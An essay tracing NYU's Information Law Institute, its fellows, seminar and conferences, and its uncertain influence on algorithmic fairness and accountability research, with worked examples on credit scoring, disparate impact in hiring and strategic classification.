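# NYU's Information Law Institute and the study of algorithmic accountability: people, conferences, partner institutions and ideas

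## What the Information Law Institute is and how its influence can be judged

The Information Law Institute (ILI) is a research centre at New York University School of Law that studies how law and new information technologies affect each other. Privacy has been its main subject for most of its history. From about 2007 it also housed or brought together many of the people who turned the fairness and accountability of algorithms into a research field, including Solon Barocas, now of Microsoft Research. Their ties to the Institute are easy to document, but it is harder to tell whether the Institute caused any of what followed. The answer depends on what kind of organisation it is and what records it has left.

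### Directors, fellows and money

NYU Law lists the Information Law Institute under "Centers & Institutes" in the site menu on the Institute's *Contact Us* page. The Institute describes itself as an "academic center" whose work should serve the public interest and inform policymaking. It is not a department and grants no degrees. Barocas, who was an affiliate of the Institute, earned his doctorate in NYU's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, according to a speaker biography from the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association. *Research Fellowship at NYU Law* (2011), a job notice from the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy, places the Institute within the law school's Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy.

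Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher by training, founded the Institute's weekly seminar, the Privacy Research Group (PRG), and directed the Institute until 2016. Her NYU chair was in media, culture and communication, the department where Barocas studied. It is less clear when she became director. An old biography from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), *Helen Nissenbaum*, gives her title as Senior Faculty Fellow of the Institute; it must date from 2009 or earlier, because it announces a book of hers for that year. She now teaches at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, where she is founding director of the Digital Life Initiative, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Helen Nissenbaum*. She is still a "Faculty Partner" of the Information Law Institute.

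Katherine Strandburg became faculty director in July 2016, according to *Katherine Jo Strandburg*, her entry in Justia's directory of lawyers. She has a doctorate in physics and worked at Argonne National Laboratory before law school. She also runs the PRG and is a faculty director of the Engelberg Center, according to Lawfare's *Katherine J. Strandburg*, so the two centres remain close. The research director, Sebastian Benthall, applies computational economics and simulations of many interacting agents to data protection and the governance of AI.

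The Information Law Institute's *People* page lists a long roster alongside these two for 2026-27. Mimee Xu, who finished a computer science doctorate at NYU in 2025, is the only person under the heading "ILI Fellows". Another eleven are "affiliated fellows", most of whom work or study elsewhere, for example at Tel Aviv, Oxford or the London School of Economics. The roster also has six faculty members and senior fellows, five affiliated professors, three graduate student fellows, a number of law students and one practitioner, Albert Fox Cahn, who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Any count of the Institute's fellows therefore has to allow for ties that range from a research post at the Institute to a loose affiliation with someone employed on another continent.

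The funded posts are few and short. In 2011, the Institute advertised "one or more" one-year fellowships in privacy law and policy, paid for by Microsoft. Microsoft paid again two years later (Nissenbaum, 2013, *Privacy Research Fellowship at NYU Available for 2013-14*). Ira Rubinstein, one of the supervisors in both years, had spent seventeen years in Microsoft's law department. Both notices left room for fellows to pursue their own research agendas, so the grants are weak evidence that Microsoft steered the work. But the Institute did rely partly on Microsoft's money to train people in those years.

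By January 2016 the terms were slightly more generous. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *NYU Information Law Institute Research Fellowships Available for 2016-17* (2016), which lists Nissenbaum as director, offered one year with the possibility of a second. Applicants needed a law degree or a doctorate. Fellows had to live in the New York area, do their own and joint research, help plan events and attend the PRG every week. The advertised subjects were privacy, information and data ethics, and cybersecurity. The Center's *NYU Information Law Institute Research Fellowships Available for 2018-19* (2018) replaced cybersecurity with "algorithms and automated decision-making". The Institute had already held a conference on governing algorithms in 2013, so its job notices lagged several years behind its work and are not a reliable way to date its interest in algorithms.

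### The weekly seminar

Speakers at the Privacy Research Group present work in progress, so the Information Law Institute generally limits attendance to researchers and students who can commit to coming regularly, and offers everyone else a mailing list, according to its *Privacy Research Group* page. The rule makes sense because people are more willing to show an unfinished argument to colleagues they see every week than to a public audience.

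The autumn 2026 calendar shows the range of topics. Aileen Nielsen presented measurements showing that American states copy from one another's privacy statutes about 90% of the text of a typical definition or consumer right, and about 80% of a typical obligation on firms. Dani Vilardell and Sunoo Park, a computer scientist who also has a law degree, criticised a European court ruling on when data count as personal. Benthall argued that an auditor cannot establish that an AI agent acts with care and loyalty towards its user only by watching what it does, and also needs to know how the software around the model works. Sevinj Novruzova, who heads an ethics and compliance section at AZCON Holding, presented a plan for a publication on making middle managers answerable for ethics.

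Law students attend these talks alongside computer scientists and philosophers, and some of the students present. In November 2025 Nofar Shemla Kadosh, a doctoral student in law, and Xu, the computer scientist, gave a joint talk called "The Privacy of the Mind". They took the project to the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in 2026. Student fellows also compile a weekly news digest. The 11 November 2026 edition, on the Privacy Research Group's *Blog* (2026), covers a complaint against a telehealth company over patients' data and a standoff between New York City schools and Google over AI features in search.

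If the Institute changed how people think, this seminar is a likely place for that to have happened, but it is also where there is the least evidence. The public calendar goes back to autumn 2012 and lists a date, speaker and title for most meetings. It doesn't record who objected to what, or which drafts changed as a result.

### Accountability and fairness, by way of a credit score

Algorithmic accountability is the study and practice of making those who build or use automated decision systems answer for what the systems do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) breaks the idea into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The paper takes this framework from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who considers an actor accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and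 justify itself to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a journalist, that can question it, judge it and perhaps see it punished.

Lenders use a credit score, a number computed from a person's borrowing history, to predict whether that person will repay. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the score is low, the bank, the firm that designed the score, or the agency that supplied a faulty record might have to explain the refusal to the applicant or a regulator. In 1996, Nissenbaum described four barriers to this kind of accountability, which Cooper and colleagues revisit. Many people contribute to a system, so no single person seems to blame. Developers treat bugs as bad luck. A clerk can blame the computer. Companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for the harm it does.

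Algorithmic fairness, by contrast, concerns whether the decisions themselves treat people justly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes two kinds of view. Some judge fairness by comparing how two people or groups fare, while others hold that an algorithm can be unfair without any comparison, for instance because it is inaccurate or obscure. Much of the technical literature takes the comparative view, and simple arithmetic shows why it has been so contentious.

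Suppose a score sorts 100 loan applicants from each of two groups into "high" and "low". In both groups, 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers would repay, so a given score means the same thing in either group. But 75 people in the first group score high, compared with 25 in the second, and the bank lends only to high scorers. In the first group, 65 people would repay (60 high scorers and 5 low scorers), and 60 of them, or 92%, get a loan. In the second group, 35 would repay (20 high scorers and 15 low scorers), but only 20 of them, or 57%, get a loan. The bank treats equal scores alike, yet it is far more likely to reject a creditworthy applicant from the second group. Computer scientists proved in 2016 that when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general both mean the same thing for each group and produce errors equally often in each.

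Real scores show a similar pattern. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) examined FICO scores, a common American credit score, and found that under a single race-blind cut-off, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Giving non-defaulters in every group the same chance of qualifying requires a separate cut-off for each group. In the paper's lending model, using these separate cut-offs kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3% for the race-blind rule and 69.8% for a rule that approves the same share of every group.

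Part of the problem is the data. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that widely used credit scores predict default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, mainly because their credit files contain little information. A better formula would not fix this. The paper estimates that if scores were equally precise for all groups, about half of the gap in approval rates would disappear.

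Whether a lender must answer for such gaps is now in dispute in the United States. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more, whatever the intent. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, finalised a rule under which it will stop using the doctrine to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the bureau's changes on 29 October, according to an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

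### Four routes of influence and the missing comparison

An institute can shape a field like this one by training people, bringing them together, helping to start other organisations and supplying ideas. The evidence for each kind of influence is different and has its own weakness.

The main record of the Institute's training is a staff list, which names 59 former fellows, the earliest from 2001-02, and gives present employers for most of them. The list alone doesn't show how much the Institute contributed to their careers. Some stayed for years, but Jonathan Zittrain, now at Harvard, was there only for the spring of 2008. The Institute also asked applicants for publications and references, and in 2016 and 2018 it gave preference to people who had already shown an interest in its subjects. Such people might well have done the same work elsewhere. Fellows had other teachers too. NYU's media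 department has at least as fair a claim to credit for Barocas as the Institute does, and so does Princeton for the years just after his doctorate.

Programmes and lists of events record how the Institute has brought people together. NYU Law's list for the Institute runs from the Governing Algorithms conference of May 2013 to a workshop on fiduciary duties and AI in June 2026, and it includes social events such as a "Welcome Back Happy Hour" from September 2024. A programme can prove that two people spoke on the same day, but not that they first met there or that either learned anything from the other.

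A new organisation's founding documents can show who signed them, who provided money and who provided space, but seldom who else would have helped if those people had not. The Institute's list includes a July 2016 event called AI Now, and a research institute of the same name followed, but we can't tell from the shared name how much of the founding work was done at NYU Law.

Ideas are the easiest part of the record to check, because they appear in texts with dates and citations, but it is hard to decide whose they were. Nissenbaum published the four barriers in 1996, five years before the first fellow on the Institute's list arrived, and returned to them with colleagues in 2022, six years after giving up the directorship. That line of thought is therefore more Nissenbaum's than the Institute's. Some of the field's vocabulary also came from outside Nissenbaum's circle. *Designing Accountable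 Systems* (2021) credits the prominence of the term "algorithmic accountability" to Nicholas Diakopoulos, who wrote about how journalists might investigate algorithms and is not among the Institute's listed fellows.

None of these records shows what would have happened without the Institute, and the field's growth has another strong explanation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this controversy "jumpstarted" the literature on algorithmic fairness. If so, much of that literature would probably exist without the Institute. The Institute held its first conferences on algorithms in 2013 and 2015, before the controversy, so it was not merely following a fashion. But those dates do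 not establish that researchers who arrived after 2016 learned anything from the people already working in the field.

Outside evidence of the Institute's influence, such as an acknowledgement in a paper or a history by someone with no tie to NYU, would be most useful. Such evidence is limited because the Institute and its alumni wrote so much of the record themselves. Zimmer (2008), in *Helen Nissenbaum*, warmly praised the experience of working with Nissenbaum while advertising a fellowship there; Zimmer had been a fellow until the year before. Barocas forwarded Nissenbaum's 2013 notice to a mailing list of internet researchers. These examples are good evidence that the network was loyal, but weaker evidence of what it achieved.

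The Institute's pages are also unreliable in places. The 2026-27 roster still lists a professor's visit for spring 2025. The list of alumni dates the fellowship of Andrew Selbst, Barocas's co-author, to 2011-12, but the seminar calendar dates it to 2012-13. A one-year discrepancy can make it unclear whether a piece of work began during a fellowship or after it ended.

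## Fellowship and seminar records: Solon Barocas, his contemporaries, and the ties to Princeton and Data & Society

### Where the fellows went

The Information Law Institute lists 59 former fellows and gives a present employer for 49 of them. Of those 49, 41 have university posts, including Philip Weiser, who is also Colorado's attorney general. The other eight work at places such as Microsoft Research, the RAND Corporation and ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator. Most fellows therefore stayed in research, which is unsurprising because the Institute had asked applicants for publications.

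The table lists nine fellows whose later work bears on algorithms and data, with one talk that each gave at the Privacy Research Group.

| Fellow | Years at the Institute | Present employer | A talk at the seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solon Barocas | 2007-12 | Microsoft Research | How Data Mining Discriminates (2014) |
| Andrew Selbst | 2011-12 | UCLA | Negligence and AI's Human Users (2019) |
| Malte Ziewitz | 2012-14 | Cornell | What does transparency conceal? (2013) |
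| Luke Stark | 2012-16 | Western University | The Emotional Context of Information Privacy (2013) |
| Seda Gürses | 2013-15 | TU Delft | Privacy is Don't Ask, Confidentiality is Don't Tell (2013) |
| Karen Levy | 2014-16 | Cornell | Privacy, Professionalism, and Techno-Legal Regulation of U.S. Truckers (2012) |
| Daniel Susser | 2015-16 | Cornell | Against the Collection/Use Distinction (2016) |
| Julia Powles | 2017-18 | University of Western Australia | AI: The Stories We Weave; The Questions We Leave (2018) |
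| Salomé Viljoen | 2019-21 | Michigan | Algorithmic Realism (2019) |

Barocas stayed five years, longer than anyone else on the list. Eleven other fellows overlapped with him, but of those only Selbst is in the table. The others in the table arrived as Barocas was leaving or later, so the nine were never a single cohort.

They saw more of one another than their fellowship dates suggest. Levy spoke at the seminar in September 2012, two years before her fellowship began, and Barocas spoke there again in 2014, 2015 and 2019.

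Several of them have since joined Cornell. Levy, Susser and Ziewitz work there, and Nissenbaum is at Cornell Tech. Barocas joined the university's information science faculty in July 2017, according to the Federalist Society. He is now an adjunct there and co-leads an initiative on AI, policy and practice, according to Microsoft Research's *Solon Barocas*. These records don't show who recruited whom, or whether a year or two at NYU helped anyone get the job. But Cornell has paid for much of the group's work since then, so that work can't simply be credited to NYU.

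### How much of Barocas's work the Institute can claim

As a student fellow, Barocas had a looser tie to the Institute than a funded researcher would have had, and it is hard to separate what he learned there from what he learned in the media department he shared with Nissenbaum. *Solon Barocas*, an old profile from a social computing centre at UC Irvine, describes a dissertation on the challenges that data mining posed to "privacy, fairness, and autonomy", particularly in marketing and sales. Data mining means searching large sets of records for patterns that can predict something.

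In a 2014 interview in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *How Big Data Discriminates*, Barocas said he had worked on the indirect effects of big data since his master's degree in 2004, three years before he came to the Institute.

The Institute has a stronger claim to credit for the legal half of Barocas's best-known paper, which he wrote with Selbst. Selbst designed circuits as an electrical engineer before law school and later held a privacy research fellowship at the Institute. He told the IAPP that the paper began with a conversation on a New York street, when Barocas described the many ways he had found that data mining could unintentionally discriminate and Selbst answered, "I think this breaks anti-discrimination law."

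Such conversations are more likely at a centre that takes in both media scholars and lawyers. But Selbst's dates are uncertain. The two were fellows at the same time if he came in 2011, but not if he came a year later. Neither the alumni list nor the seminar calendar records where they met.

Barocas and Selbst had both finished their fellowships when Barocas presented their paper to the Privacy Research Group on 16 April 2014. By that summer Barocas was at Princeton, and Selbst was at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The draft won a prize at the 2014 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, and they planned to revise it using comments from the conference and elsewhere. The seminar was one of several audiences that may have improved the paper.

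### "Big Data's Disparate Impact"

Barocas and Selbst's finished article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2016. It examines what US employment law can do about an employer whose software discriminates without anyone intending it. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a legal scholar who is not on the Institute's list, chose it for the Institute for the Future of Work's library. In his note there, also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, he calls the article "the classic starting point for debates about algorithmic bias" but says its legal analysis is limited to the United States.

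Barocas and Selbst's *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already explained the argument in plain terms to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. It began with the choice of target. An employer may want "good" staff, but a computer needs a measurable target, such as sales or months in the job. Reasonable people will disagree about which measure to use, and each choice can favour a different group.

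The model then learns from past examples, whose labels can reflect discrimination. If managers have consistently rejected graduates of historically Black colleges or women's colleges, the model learns to reject them too. If managers have underrated disabled employees, the model treats those ratings as accurate. Even accurate records can perpetuate the harm, because people may really have performed worse in a workplace that was hostile to them.

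In his November 2014 review of the draft for the online journal Jotwell, James Grimmelmann retold the classic case of St George's Hospital, which trained a program to copy its staff's assessments of medical school applicants. The program matched their assessments 90% to 95% of the time. The staff's decisions had been racist and sexist, so the program's were as well.

The examples can also be a poor sample. Suppose a firm has employed few older people, and the ones who did well had different backgrounds from its successful younger staff. The model will mostly learn which backgrounds predict success among younger staff.

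Another problem is the employer's choice of which details, or "features", to record. Many employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may be a poor guide to the applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended prestigious universities, so the employer misjudges them more often. Better information exists, but it costs more to collect than the name of a university.

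Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because other features can serve as proxies for it. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would leave, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors. It dropped the measure because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance could stand in for race. Other companies kept using it. Proxies can also be much less obvious. Grimmelmann suggested that birth year, car colour and favourite brand of potato chips might together reveal someone's national origin.

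An employer could also look for such proxies on purpose, to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. They thought it the less urgent problem because intentional discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way of hiding it.

### A hiring model that favours short commutes

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. A disparate impact case under it has three stages. The applicants show that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to use a less discriminatory practice that would achieve the same goals.

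Suppose an employer wants people who will stay for at least a year, and its model favours short commutes. A hundred people apply from each of two groups. Fifty in the first group and 30 in the second live nearby, and the employer hires all 80. The second group's selection rate is 30%, which is 0.6 of the first group's 50%. Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have had to hire 40 people from the second group to reach that ratio.

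Now suppose that in both groups, 80% of people with short commutes would stay a year, as would 60% of everyone else. Then 70 of the 100 applicants in the first group would stay if hired, and 66 of the 100 in the second. The groups barely differ in how many would stay, which is what the employer cares about, but the model hires from the first at a much higher rate.

The applicants could easily show the disparity. The employer would reply that keeping staff matters and that commuting distance does predict who stays. The applicants would then need an alternative. Choosing 40 people at random from each group would remove the disparity, but only about 54 of the 80 would stay the year, instead of 64. The employer could say, with some justification, that this does not achieve the same goal.

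Barocas and Selbst describe models like this one as "too good", meaning that the models do harm by accurately reflecting an unequal world. Disparate impact law handles that badly, since the main test under the Guidelines is whether a selection method predicts something that matters for the job.

The law ought to deal more easily with models that are not good enough, because the employer could fix them, but in practice these cases are hard too. Standard tests compare a model with the same biased records it learned from, so the model appears to work well. Many employers also buy their software and can't repair it, which makes it difficult to argue that they "refuse" to use a better version. A stricter test of business necessity would catch these models, but Barocas and Selbst thought it would nearly end the use of data mining in hiring.

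They did not want that. They asked the EEOC to build technical expertise, and they pointed out that employers can change the job as well as the selection method. More training or a more family-friendly workplace could change who succeeds. In the commuting example, the employer might help pay for travel.

The article also concludes that the problem exposes a conflict between two ideas of what discrimination law is for. One is that the law should stop employers from sorting people by race or sex at all. The other is that it should keep historically disadvantaged groups from being held down, which may mean taking race or sex into account. An employer who adjusts the commuting model to hire more people from the second group satisfies the second idea but may violate the first. I find this the most durable part of the argument, because no improvement in the software would resolve the conflict.

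The legal remedy has become weaker since then. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that the commission's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out that employers remain liable under Title VII itself and under state and local laws, though federal enforcement may change. The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advised employers to keep checking their hiring methods for adverse impact.

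### What the seminar calendar shows

The Privacy Research Group was slow to take up algorithms as a subject of its own. In the five academic years up to spring 2017, the Information Law Institute's calendar lists only three talks whose titles mention algorithms, machine learning, data mining or AI. None was in 2012-13, and the first was Barocas's talk on data mining. These counts leave out sessions with no stated topic. The number rose to four in 2017-18 and to 6 of 22 in 2018-19, then fell to two in 2019-20 and to none in 2020-21, when seven of the calendar's entries give only a speaker's name. Since then there have been at least four a year, with 7 of 21 in 2024-25 and 6 of 21 in 2025-26.

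Present or former fellows gave all six talks in 2018-19, one jointly with Strandburg. Eli Siems argued for a disparate impact regime covering every machine-learning decision, and Mason Marks spoke about algorithmic discrimination against disabled people. These later fellows had taken up the problem that Barocas and Selbst brought to the seminar in 2014. In 2025-26, people on the Institute's roster gave only two of the six talks.

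Titles are a crude guide, and the count misses a 2019 talk on predictive policing and another that year, by Margarita Boyarskaya and Barocas, called "What is a Proxy and why is it a Problem?" It also misses work that approached inequality through privacy, such as a March 2015 talk by Levy and Alice Marwick, a fellow in 2009-10, on class, race and gender in privacy research. *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (2017), a law review article they wrote with Madden and Gilman, concerns the vulnerabilities of poor Americans.

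The larger gap is that the calendar begins after Barocas's fellowship ended, so it can't show what he heard or said at the seminar as a fellow.

Acknowledgements give some idea of how much the meetings helped the people who attended. Cofone, a fellow in 2017-18, later published an article in the *Hastings Law Journal* arguing that the law should have firms modify the data that goes into an algorithm, instead of just removing sensitive attributes. He thanks Nissenbaum and at least five other former fellows, including Selbst and Powles. Academics thank people generously, but these thanks are better evidence of an exchange of ideas than names on the same staff list.

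### Princeton and "Accountable Algorithms"

In a review for Jotwell, Grimmelmann described Barocas and Selbst's paper as a meeting of two traditions, an "NYU School" of internet scholars led by Nissenbaum and a "Princeton School" around the computer scientist Ed Felten that valued technical rigour and practical problem-solving. His account is useful because he was outside the Institute, although he credited Nissenbaum's circle and did not name the Institute itself.

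Barocas was the main link between the two. He spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which the university's computer science department and public policy school run together. He also helped organise a conference on web privacy and transparency at Princeton in 2014.

He then wrote *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) with Kroll, Huey, Felten and three others, and the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* published it in 2017. The article questions the common demand that organisations publish their code. Full disclosure can expose private information and help tax cheats avoid an audit. Ordinary citizens may also learn little from the code, or have no way to know whether the organisation used it.

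"Accountable Algorithms" proposes using cryptography to check an organisation's decisions while keeping its rule secret. The organisation first fixes the rule and publishes a "commitment", a string of characters computed from it. The string does not reveal the rule, but the organisation cannot later substitute a different one without being caught. With each decision it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed rule, applied to the person's data, produces that result, without seeing the rule or the data. A court could still order the organisation to disclose the rule.

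The blog post *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a shorter account of the work, suggests that policymakers think in terms of "invariants", facts about a system that hold for any input. Policymakers could decide which facts they need to know and then require a system that makes those facts checkable.

A proof of this kind shows that an organisation followed its rule, not that the rule is fair. The employer in the commuting example could prove that it applied the same rule to all 200 applicants, and the selection ratio would still be 0.6. Kim (2017) made a similar objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes because bias often comes from society and not from the code. Kim defended auditing, in which investigators compare a system's inputs and outputs to see whether it disadvantages particular groups. The commuting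 case needs an audit of this kind.

Most of the credit for "Accountable Algorithms" belongs to Princeton. The paper acknowledges NYU's smaller part by thanking participants at a conference on accountability and algorithms at NYU's law school.

### Data & Society

Data & Society is a research institute in New York founded by danah boyd, who studies technology and society. People also linked it to the Information Law Institute. Data & Society's *Solon Barocas* lists Barocas as an affiliate, and its publication entries describe Levy as a fellow in 2016 and Selbst as a postdoctoral scholar in 2018. Barocas also served on the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, a Data & Society project that the National Science Foundation funded.

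These posts led to a good deal of joint work. In 2016 Barocas and Levy wrote about "refractive surveillance", in which watching one group of people affects another. For example, a shop might track its customers and use the results to cut its workers' hours. Nine months earlier, the two had given a joint talk at the Privacy Research Group on privacy as a means of economic redistribution. Barocas wrote with boyd in 2017 about how data scientists deal with ethics, and with Selbst in 2018 about calls for explainable machines.

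Levy's posts at the two organisations fell close together, so either could deserve credit for supporting the work with Barocas. Selbst was at Data & Society at least five years after his NYU fellowship began, so the Institute's part in that later work is much less direct.

The same publication can also appear in several organisations' records. Data & Society lists "Accountable Algorithms" among its affiliates' work because Barocas was an affiliate and two of the other authors were advisers. Princeton keeps a copy in its repository. Adding up each organisation's publications would therefore overstate how much the network published.

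The biographies show that Barocas, Levy and Selbst moved between these institutions and kept working together. A formal partnership between the institutions would need separate evidence, such as a joint grant or a jointly run event, because a university or research institute can appoint an affiliate without agreeing to share money, staff or a programme with that person's other employers.

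## Conference records: from Governing Algorithms to FAccT and the AI Now Institute

### Governing Algorithms

The Information Law Institute's first conference on algorithms, Governing Algorithms, took place at NYU on 16 and 17 May 2013. Barocas, Sophie Hood, Nissenbaum and Malte Ziewitz organised it, according to Ziewitz's mailing-list announcement, *Governing Algorithms* (2013). The Institute hosted it with NYU's media department. The Intel Science & Technology Center for Social Computing, which Intel funded, also supported the event.

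Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013), three of the organisers, wrote *Governing Algorithms*, a twelve-page "provocation piece" for the speakers to answer. They noted that people were crediting algorithms with everything from guiding a billion travellers to writing symphonies as beautiful as Beethoven's. They asked what algorithms "do", what part the word plays in people's arguments, and how to turn "the problem of algorithms" into something worth studying, but not yet how to make an algorithm fair.

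According to NYU Law, each of the four panels began with one scholar's written response to the piece, and two others then replied. Tarleton Gillespie discussed the algorithms that determine what information counts as relevant, and Frank Pasquale, a law professor, discussed finance. Lucas Introna distinguished an algorithm's code from what it does in use, and Daniel Neyland described working on the ethics of a video surveillance system.

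The mix of disciplines was unusual, and not always easy. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist then at IBM, replied to Pasquale. In *Occupy algorithms*, his later account of the event, Hardt (2013) recalled spending about an hour on the phrase "socio-technical performativity of algorithms", believing he had understood it, and then forgetting what it meant. Ziewitz told a similar story about a technical term, in which a young man in the audience asked, as the conference ended, what an algorithm actually was.

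Ziewitz told that story in *Governing Algorithms* (2016), his introduction to a special issue of the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* that published five papers from the conference. He criticised what he called an "algorithmic drama", in which writers first present algorithms as powerful and then treat the difficulty of understanding them as further proof of their power. The papers looked at particular cases instead. Introna studied how the plagiarism detector Turnitin affects academic writing, and Tal Zarsky, a law professor, questioned common claims that credit rankings are flawed and discriminatory. None of the computer scientists who had spoken at NYU contributed a paper, so the published record of the conference is mostly social science and law.

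It drew attention outside NYU quickly. Musiani (2013), in *Governance by algorithms*, was already quoting the organisers' announcement in August.

### Books in the home

Pasquale argued that financial firms had used algorithms to justify arbitrary practices and evade regulation, and blamed secrecy for much of the trouble with credit scores. The industry's usual defence is that people would manipulate a score if they knew how it worked. Hardt thought this defence had some merit and connected it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour.

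The law does not apply to everything a computer might classify. It is safe to publish the criteria a program uses to sort rocks, because rocks, unlike people, don't respond to them. Hardt had read that the number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of a child's success at high school. But if a school used this in its entrance test, parents would soon start buying books to improve their children's chances.

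Suppose 200 children apply to such a school, and 100 of them would do well there. Of those 100, 80 come from homes with 120 books and 20 from homes with 50. Of the other 100, 20 come from homes with 120 books and 80 from homes with 50. The school's secret rule is to admit anyone with at least 100 books at home. It admits 80 children who would do well and rejects 80 who would not, so it is right about 160 of the 200.

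Then the school publishes its rule. Used books cost $2 each, and every family would pay up to $200 for a place. Families with 50 books can reach the threshold by spending $100, so they all do. The school now admits everyone and is right about only 100 children, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Hardt wondered in his post whether a computer could learn a rule provably robust to this, and guessed there was "room for an interesting notion here". Two years later, he and three other computer scientists developed the idea in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which treats the problem as a game between two players. One publishes a rule, knowing what it costs the other to change their features. The other then changes them whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

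The school can solve this by anticipating that families will buy books and setting the bar higher. If it asks for 200 books, a family with 120 will spend $160 on 80 more, but a family with 50 won't spend the $300 it would need. The school again admits the 100 children it would have admitted under the secret rule, and is right about 160 of the 200 children.

This solution leads a hundred families to spend $160 each on books that nobody needs. It also depends on every family being willing to spend about the same. If richer families with few books would pay $300, the school would partly be selecting for wealth.

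Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn such rules when costs are fairly simple, as they are with books. They also proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. In a test on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. They hoped the analysis would show when a public rule can work about as well as a secret one and when secrecy is necessary, the point on which Pasquale and the industry disagreed.

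"Strategic Classification" opens with the books example and cites an article on credit scoring that Pasquale co-wrote, but its acknowledgements do not mention the NYU conference. The blog post is better evidence of a connection, because in it Hardt sets out the problem while replying to Pasquale. The panel gave Hardt a reason to write the question down, though the example didn't come from the panel and he might have reached the question anyway.

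The idea lasted. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) mapped the citations linking papers from the field's main conference to other work. One of the ten largest clusters concerned strategic responses to algorithms, and its most-cited paper was "Strategic Classification". This is probably the clearest case of an argument made at an Institute event developing into a line of technical research.

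### Where FAT/ML came from

Hardt and Barocas organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) on 12 December 2014. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference held in Montreal that year. The workshop may have grown directly out of Governing Algorithms, the NYU conference that Barocas had helped organise and Hardt had spoken at 19 months earlier.

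Some of the questions carried over too. Hardt and Barocas raised the gaming problem in their call for the NeurIPS workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, asking whether a classifier can remain accurate "if the statistical signal it relies on is exposed to public scrutiny". The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on the closing panel. Her mathbabe post, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), describes an argument at the workshop about whether credit scoring models should be open source and what feedback loops would follow. Pasquale, Zarsky and Hardt had debated much the same thing at NYU.

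But at the time, Hardt and Barocas gave a different reason for holding the workshop, one that didn't involve NYU. They cited a 2014 White House report on big data, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. "Our workshop takes up this call," they wrote. This may not be the whole explanation, since they may also have cited the White House so that a technical conference would take them seriously.

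Hardt had also been working on fairness before he came to the conference. He wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) with Cynthia Dwork and three others, and it proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Its acknowledgements credit a conversation with the computer scientist Amos Fiat for starting the project. They also thank Zarsky, so at least one of the legal scholars on Hardt's NYU panel had already been in touch with his group. Dwork's account of how she came to the subject, in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), does not mention NYU either. She says that after years of work on privacy she wanted a new problem with some social importance, and could see that algorithms would affect people's loans and education.

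Researchers at the University of Pisa had published a paper on "discrimination-aware data mining" even earlier, in 2008. O'Neil wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about these questions in 2011, which shows how little the different groups knew of one another. Ochigame's *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) goes back to the seventeenth century.

The list of speakers is also evidence against a simple line of descent, since none of the people whose talks O'Neil described had been on the programme at Governing Algorithms. Several were computer scientists, including Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll, who presented the work on verifiable decisions that became "Accountable Algorithms".

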